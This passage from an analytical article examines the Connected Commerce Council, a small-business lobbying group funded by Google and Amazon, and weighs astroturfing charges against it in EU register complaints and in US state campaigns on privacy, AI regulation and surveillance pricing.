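3C also lobbied in the European Union, where lobbyists who want regular access to lawmakers must join the Transparency Register, a public list with a code of conduct. A small secretariat checks the entries and handles complaints. 3C came to its attention twice in 2022, in cases that are easy to confuse.

Retzlaff told TechCrunch that the register sent 3C the earlier inquiry in March 2022, that 3C responded, and that the case closed on 2 June with 3C's filing "accurate and to the satisfaction of the Transparency Register". His is the only published account of that inquiry, and he did not say what prompted it or whether 3C had to correct anything.

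On 13 October three social-democratic members of the European Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, filed nine new complaints against eight organisations, according to TechCrunch's *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022). The complaints named Google, Amazon, Meta, 3C and four other industry groups. They concerned lobbying over the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and business users, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content and advertising. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, the three lawmakers alleged that the companies had given smaller groups money and instructions, and that those groups had "pretended to be the official representatives of SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). The lawmakers wanted the organisations'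 lobbyists barred from EU institutions if the secretariat upheld the complaints.

Tang argued that Google, Amazon and Meta had accepted the register's code by joining it, and that the code forbids registrants to obstruct the register. In his view, "having another organization lobbying on their behalf is obstructing". He gave 3C as an example. When lawmakers looked up 3C after it contacted them, he said of the group, "they are not connected to anyone".

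Google replied that its partnership with 3C was "clearly and transparently listed on our declaration". That is a good answer to the charge that Google hid the connection, but it doesn't fully answer Tang's point. A lawmaker who received a letter from 3C would naturally look up 3C, and Lomas found that 3C's entry listed no members and no memberships of other organisations. To find the link, the lawmaker would have had to suspect Google already and read Google's entry.

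Amazon said that it "has not asked the Connected Commerce Council to lobby" on any European legislation and did not work with 3C in Europe. This may well be true, but Amazon and Google were 3C's only funders in March 2022, when 3C had not yet given up its European work, so one or both were presumably paying for that work. Amazon's spokesman declined to comment when TechCrunch asked how the company's American support for 3C related to Europe.

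In its register entry, 3C said it had stopped advocating on EU policy as of 1 May 2022. Lomas observed that this came shortly after negotiators had agreed on both laws, which would fit a group that had come to Brussels only to influence them. 3C may have had other reasons. The register's inquiry was still open, and 30 April was the deadline for existing registrants to meet new, more detailed disclosure rules, according to the Transparency Register Management Board's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022*. 3C has not publicly explained the timing.

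There is little published evidence about 3C's own conduct in Brussels. Most of the detail in Lomas's report concerns other groups, including two campaigns that had not registered. Tang's remark shows that 3C contacted lawmakers, but not what it asked them to do or whether a partner had seen the request first.

Retzlaff answered the October complaints by pointing to the case that had closed in June. The June decision could support 3C if both cases concerned the accuracy of its entry, but it could not have settled allegations made only afterwards, particularly the claim that technology companies had instructed 3C.

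No published record shows how the October complaints ended. The Management Board reported that the secretariat received 65 complaints in 2022 and found 55 of them admissible. It closed 44 of those after the registrants cooperated, and 11 were still open at the end of the year. It imposed no measures as a result of a complaint that year, so 3C and the other seven organisations were not sanctioned over the complaints in 2022. The board did not name the organisations involved. The October complaints inspired a hotline for tip-offs about technology lobbying in February 2023, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyLeaks, new hotline to expose shady Big Tech lobbying, is launched* (2023) does not report the outcome of the complaints.

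A closed case would not have cleared 3C completely, because the secretariat usually resolves complaints by getting registrants to correct or explain their entries rather than by investigating who gave whom instructions. In February 2024 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the secretariat's handling of complaints and asked it to investigate more thoroughly (*Ombudsman calls on EU Transparency Register Secretariat to improve how it investigates*, 2024). That decision did not concern 3C, but it is another reason not to read much into the closing of Retzlaff's case.

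## The state campaigns on privacy and AI, 2025 to 2026

After 3C gave up its European work in 2022, it kept lobbying American state legislatures. In a review of 2024 advertised on its sign-up page, 3C counts more than 50 small businesses that dealt directly with lawmakers, "from Maine to California". That is a tiny share of the 15,000 or more members it claimed in 2022, though most members of any association never meet a legislator. 3C also gathers signatures for petitions, and one of these revived the astroturf charge in 2025 because Google had been asking people to sign it.

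### Google's emails against AB 566

Under a 2018 California law, people can tell a business not to sell or share their personal data, but they have to do it one website at a time. AB 566, a bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, required web browsers to offer a single setting that sends the request to every site. The bill mattered to Google because it makes Chrome, the world's most used browser, and sells advertising that draws on such data.

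In April 2025 Google emailed small-business owners on one of its mailing lists and asked them to sign a petition against AB 566. The petition carried 3C's name and not Google's, according to *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, an investigation that The Markup and its parent, CalMatters, published that September. Google had taken no public position on the bill. It had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had stated its position on only one, about online age verification.

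In 2022, Google and Amazon had encouraged their users to sign a petition that 3C drafted against the antitrust bills in Congress. In 2024, Google emailed small businesses about AB 3048, the forerunner of AB 566. On its *California* page, 3C called AB 3048 "a disaster for California small businesses" and invited visitors to sign a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed the bill. The Markup credits Google's campaign with blocking it, but Newsom wrote that no major mobile operating system offered such a setting and that developers should address design questions before regulators did.

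It is unknown whether Google helped 3C find David Espinoza, the boot-maker whose article 3C wrote in 2019, but in 2025 Google itself emailed people to ask them to sign 3C's petition. Those people knew that Google wanted their signatures, but a legislator who received the petition would have seen only 3C's name. Lowenthal, however, said that his office had received no signatures or outreach from small-business owners, and he learned of the emails only when a reporter asked. 3C may have collected few signatures or sent them to someone else. It is well documented that the petition did not mention Google, but there is no evidence that the omission misled anyone in Sacramento.

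Google disclosed spending nearly $700,000 that year on lobbying in California, on AB 566 among other bills. It reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, and $2,500 to the trade group TechNet, but no lobbying payment to 3C. Yet The Markup names 3C among the groups that Google pays to influence legislators on its behalf. Both statements can be true if Google gave 3C general support rather than a fee for this campaign, but neither Google nor 3C has said so. Google did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

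Before the final vote, Lowenthal amended the bill to delay it until 2027 and add liability protections for browser companies. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for tougher regulation of technology companies, blamed Google for both changes. In its newsletter *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, it accused the company of "covertly mobilizing small businesses via the Connected Commerce Council". "Covertly" is fair as far as legislators are concerned, but the evidence does not establish that Google was responsible for the amendments. When reporters asked Lowenthal who had wanted them, he mentioned only "colleagues and stakeholders", and the Chamber was also lobbying against the bill. He also had a reason to compromise, since Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before.

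Newsom signed the bill on 8 October 2025 despite the campaign, according to *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025), an announcement from EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the bill. Browser makers have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Mahoney's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026), a public explainer from the state privacy agency, which sponsored the bill. The agency's board voted in August 2026 to start updating its regulations before that date, as Swift (2026) reported in *CalPrivacy begins formal rulemaking update on Calif. opt-out preference signals*.

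### The objections of people who got the emails

Navah Hopkins, who received the April email, lives in Rhode Island and works in online advertising. Google had told her that the bill would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers". She told The Markup that the company was "intentionally misleading people" into thinking they would lose its advertising tools.

*Marketers push back on Google's attempt to derail California privacy bill*, an article in the marketing trade publication MarTech, lists more of the email's claims. Google called the required feature "new and untested technology", although Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had something like it. Google also warned that businesses would waste money on advertisements shown to people who lived far away or did not want their products. This is a better argument, since a shop with less data about its audience will probably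 target its advertising less well, though its losses would depend on how many people turn the setting on.

Other marketers joined Hopkins. Julie Friedman Bacchini, who specialises in finding sales leads, told MarTech's readers that Google was "pretty notorious for astroturfing issues like this". Louis Halton Davies wrote that data people have consented to share is "incredibly valuable to Google", while for small businesses going without it is "just annoying". He offered no figures. If he is right, a group weighing only its members' interests might have treated the bill as a nuisance, whereas 3C had called the bill's forerunner a disaster.

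All three make their living from online advertising, so their objections are harder to dismiss as ignorance of the business. But MarTech was writing about the backlash, and the views of three critics don't show what most marketers thought.

Bianca Blomquist, California director of Small Business Majority, a nonprofit that represents 85,000 small businesses, had received Google's 2024 email about the earlier bill. She was on a mailing list for Grow with Google, the company's training programme. She told The Markup that Google had collected data from partners and was "leveraging" it for advocacy. She said small-business owners and partner organisations often take positions on legislation "without having an understanding of what it does".

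Blomquist's organisation also claims to speak for small businesses, so she isn't a neutral judge of 3C. But her complaint about the mailing list doesn't depend on whether AB 566 was a good law. People had given Google their addresses to learn how to use its tools, and Google used the addresses to ask for political help.

### 3C's answer

In the spring of 2025 Rob Retzlaff, 3C's executive director, wrote to California legislators that AB 566 would make small businesses lose customer data and make their websites more expensive to run. He called it "a sweeping experiment that would jeopardize small businesses' success". In August 3C held an online press conference with two California business owners who opposed the bill. They argued that the bill's opt-out setting could accidentally drive customers away and would stop businesses from targeting ads at people who had opted out. They also said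 those people would have no way to opt back in.

One of the two, Michelle Mak, runs Mewl Baby, a baby products shop. She worried about customers who wanted her discounts but not her weekly emails, and asked, "How are we going to segment that?"

Mak seems to have misunderstood the bill. According to Mahoney, the setting lets visitors tell websites not to sell or share their personal information. A shop that emails its own customers is doing neither, so the setting should not take anyone off Mak's mailing list. The owners were right that it would limit targeted advertising, which often requires a shop to pass customer data to an advertising company. They were also partly right to worry about opting back in, because although a customer can turn the setting off, few would do that for every website just to please one shop.

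Mak may well have opposed AB 566 even if she had been given a correct account of it. But 3C had studied the bill closely enough to write to legislators about it, and should have explained it to her before having her speak to reporters.

3C spokesperson Jennifer Hodgkins declined to answer a list of questions from The Markup. She instead sent a statement that referred the reporters to 3C's letters, its press releases and the owners' remarks. She wrote that small-business owners were "deeply concerned" about the bill's effect on their ability to advertise, find customers and grow.

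This statement defends 3C's position on AB 566 but doesn't explain Google's part in the petition. That part could be innocent if 3C decided on its own to oppose the bill, wrote the petition and then asked Google, a sponsor with a large mailing list, to circulate it. Or Google might have wanted a petition without its name on it and asked 3C for one. 3C knows which happened, and a one-sentence answer would have helped its case more than another statement about worried owners.

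### One national law for AI

Meanwhile, 3C similarly argued that state AI rules aimed at technology companies would hurt the small firms that use their products. In *RFI Response*, a comment to the White House science office, 3C asked for a federal AI law that would override state laws. It argued that even the smallest businesses now sell across state lines and can't afford to follow 50 sets of rules. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order calling for a national framework. Retzlaff welcomed the order in *3C Responds to Executive Order on National AI Policy* (2025) and said that 3C's members would keep pressing Congress for a law.

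Some of 3C's examples concern small businesses directly, such as the cost to employers of Colorado's rules on software that screens job applicants. Others concern them only indirectly, such as the comment's objection to proposals that AI developers list every copyrighted work they use to train a model. That duty would fall on companies like Google and Amazon, and 3C argued that they would charge their small customers more as a result. They might, but the same argument would justify opposing almost any rule for any supplier, and 3C did not estimate how large the increase would be.

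In 2026 3C set out its case in a policy playbook with its own website, *AI at Work*. According to the site, states and municipalities introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted nearly 100 AI laws. The first of the playbook's five guidelines is a national framework that overrides state laws. The others are rules proportionate to risk, rules that can change with the technology, help with compliance, and protection for small businesses' use of AI tools.

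The smaller count is the relevant one because a failed bill costs a shop nothing. It averages fewer than three laws per state across the 38 states, and 3C does not say how many of those laws put any duty on a business that only uses an AI tool. A national law could still be simpler for a company that sells everywhere. Whether it would be better for small businesses depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws.

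3C also presents four survey findings on the site:

- 53 percent of small businesses have adopted AI tools.
- 82 percent of those using AI report revenue gains.
- 62 percent of those using AI report saving at least 40 hours a month.
- 60 percent of owners say AI helps them compete with larger companies.

It gives no source, date or sample for any of them. The most likely source is 3C's own survey of 4,004 leaders of businesses with fewer than 500 full-time employees. The firm RXN conducted it online in November and December 2025, according to 3C's *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses*. Two of the percentages appear in that summary, but as answers to different questions. In the summary, 53 percent of respondents called AI tools critical to their success, and 62 percent were excited about AI's potential. The match may be a coincidence, and 3C may have used another survey. Readers cannot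 judge the figures until 3C names the survey they came from.

Even with a good sample, the revenue figure couldn't show that AI caused the gains, because 3C gives no comparison with businesses that don't use AI. Google's 2018 Deloitte study had much the same weakness. In *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026), 3C reported that 59 percent of businesses said they would have to abandon AI tools if "costs or regulatory burdens increased". That finding is hard to interpret too, because someone who feared only a higher subscription price would also have said yes.

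The playbook's site features Sarah Wells, who sells bags for breast pumps from Fairfax, Virginia. Her company uses AI to edit photographs, handle its finances and improve its product listings, and 3C lists Google's Gemini and Amazon's AI among the company's tools. 3C does not mention on the site that Google and Amazon fund it. This information would be useful to a legislator because the two companies sell the tools that 3C wants to protect from state regulation.

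No critic appears to have made the astroturf charge about 3C's AI work. The Tech Oversight Project named 3C in a newsletter that mostly covered AI legislation, but its complaint was about the privacy bill. Wells and the other owners on the site appear under their own names and describe their own businesses, and none has publicly complained about it.

On 21 October 2026 3C held a workshop in Chicago on using AI, followed by a discussion of how to talk to lawmakers. *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026), its report on the evening, names three local owners who had taken their experiences to policymakers. One of them, Michael Salvatore, said that digital tools had helped him grow from one bike shop to five locations. A state representative, Jawaharial Williams, also spoke. 3C was open in its report about combining training with politics,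 as it had done in Atlanta in 2018. The owners told the audience that they did not need to be policy experts to take part. Shopkeepers can describe their own experience without that expertise, but those who learn about a bill only from 3C will hear only 3C's account of it.

### Discounts and surveillance pricing

3C's other 2026 campaigns were about surveillance pricing, in which a business uses customers' personal data to decide what each of them pays. Schwartz (2026) argued for the bill in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He objected to companies collecting people's browsing history and location and then charging them different prices for the same product.

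The California bill, AB 2564, passed both houses. It failed on 31 August because the Assembly did not hold a final vote on the Senate's version by midnight, as Novak (2026) reported in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. Four days later, 3C celebrated in a press release, *California Small Businesses Breathe Sigh of Relief at Failure of Bill* (2026). The headline makes a broad claim about the state's small businesses, but the release quotes two business owners and the director of a Los Angeles business coalition.

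The owners' objections were much more specific than the testimonials of 2020. Kerry Mellin, who owns EaZyHold in Calabasas, offers discounts to customers who leave items in their online carts. Mellin said the bill would have required her to tell every customer how to get those discounts, and "I probably would have stopped offering them". If all shoppers knew that abandoning a cart would lower the price, many would do it every time. A customer who had just paid full price might reply that the bill's supporters wanted shoppers to know this. But Mellin was talking about a practice in her own shop, which she understands better than any legislator does, and her argument would make sense even if no technology company had any connection to 3C.

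Later that month 3C sent the Federal Trade Commission a comment on personalised pricing. In *3C Urges FTC to Protect Small Businesses' Access to Digital Pricing* (2026), 3C supported protecting consumers from deception and asked the commission to let small businesses keep their pricing and promotional tools.

New York legislators passed the One Fair Price Act, a ban on surveillance pricing, in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*. In *Bronx Small Businesses Meet with New York Lawmakers* (2026), its account of a meeting that October, 3C asked for clarification and amendments rather than a veto. The bill already protects certain discounts and loyalty programmes, but 3C worried that the exceptions would leave out some legitimate offers.

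3C held the meeting with the Bronx Chamber of Commerce. Desmond West, who runs an IT company, said there that he regularly adjusts his prices so that start-ups can afford him. Emérita Torres, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, explained how it was meant to preserve legitimate discounts. By 3C's account, she also said she would consider what the owners had told her. As of 21 October, the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision.

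This represented small businesses far better than the AB 566 petition did. The owners gave their names and described their own prices, and the bill's sponsor could question them in person. 3C still chose whom to invite, and its partners may have had their own reasons to oppose limits on using customer data. But nobody has reported that Google or Amazon recruited people for the pricing campaigns.

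### What 3C now tells people who sign up

The 2022 reports raised two questions about 3C, whether owners knew they were joining a group that lobbies and who paid for it. Parts of 3C's website now address the first by making clear that 3C is more than a training provider. In September 2025 its recruitment page invited owners to "Join our network to fight against over-regulation" and warned that officials were considering actions that would disrupt online marketplaces.

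The general sign-up page is less clear. In June 2026, 3C's text around the form did not mention lobbying. A careful visitor could have guessed that 3C lobbies from the articles it featured on the same page, including one about owners who echoed testimony defending Google's advertising tools. 3C promised not to share people's information with third parties without their express consent, but it did not say whether filling in the form makes someone a member whom 3C may count when it writes to Congress.

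Neither page names the funders, nor does the text of 3C's home page or its staff and board page. The site's menu links to a page about partners, and The Markup reported in 2025 that 3C lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners. MarTech wrote that 3C "doesn't disclose" the two companies' funding, which is too strong if MarTech meant the whole website, but it may have meant the petition. An owner can therefore find out who funds 3C, but has to think to ask, and Espinoza didn't.

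The 2025 recruitment page is the oddest case because 3C mentions Amazon on it. 3C says it works with "Amazon sellers who understand how the current eCommerce landscape benefits their business", but does not say that Amazon funds it. Sellers who think Amazon's fees are too high would not conclude from that description that 3C wanted to hear from them.
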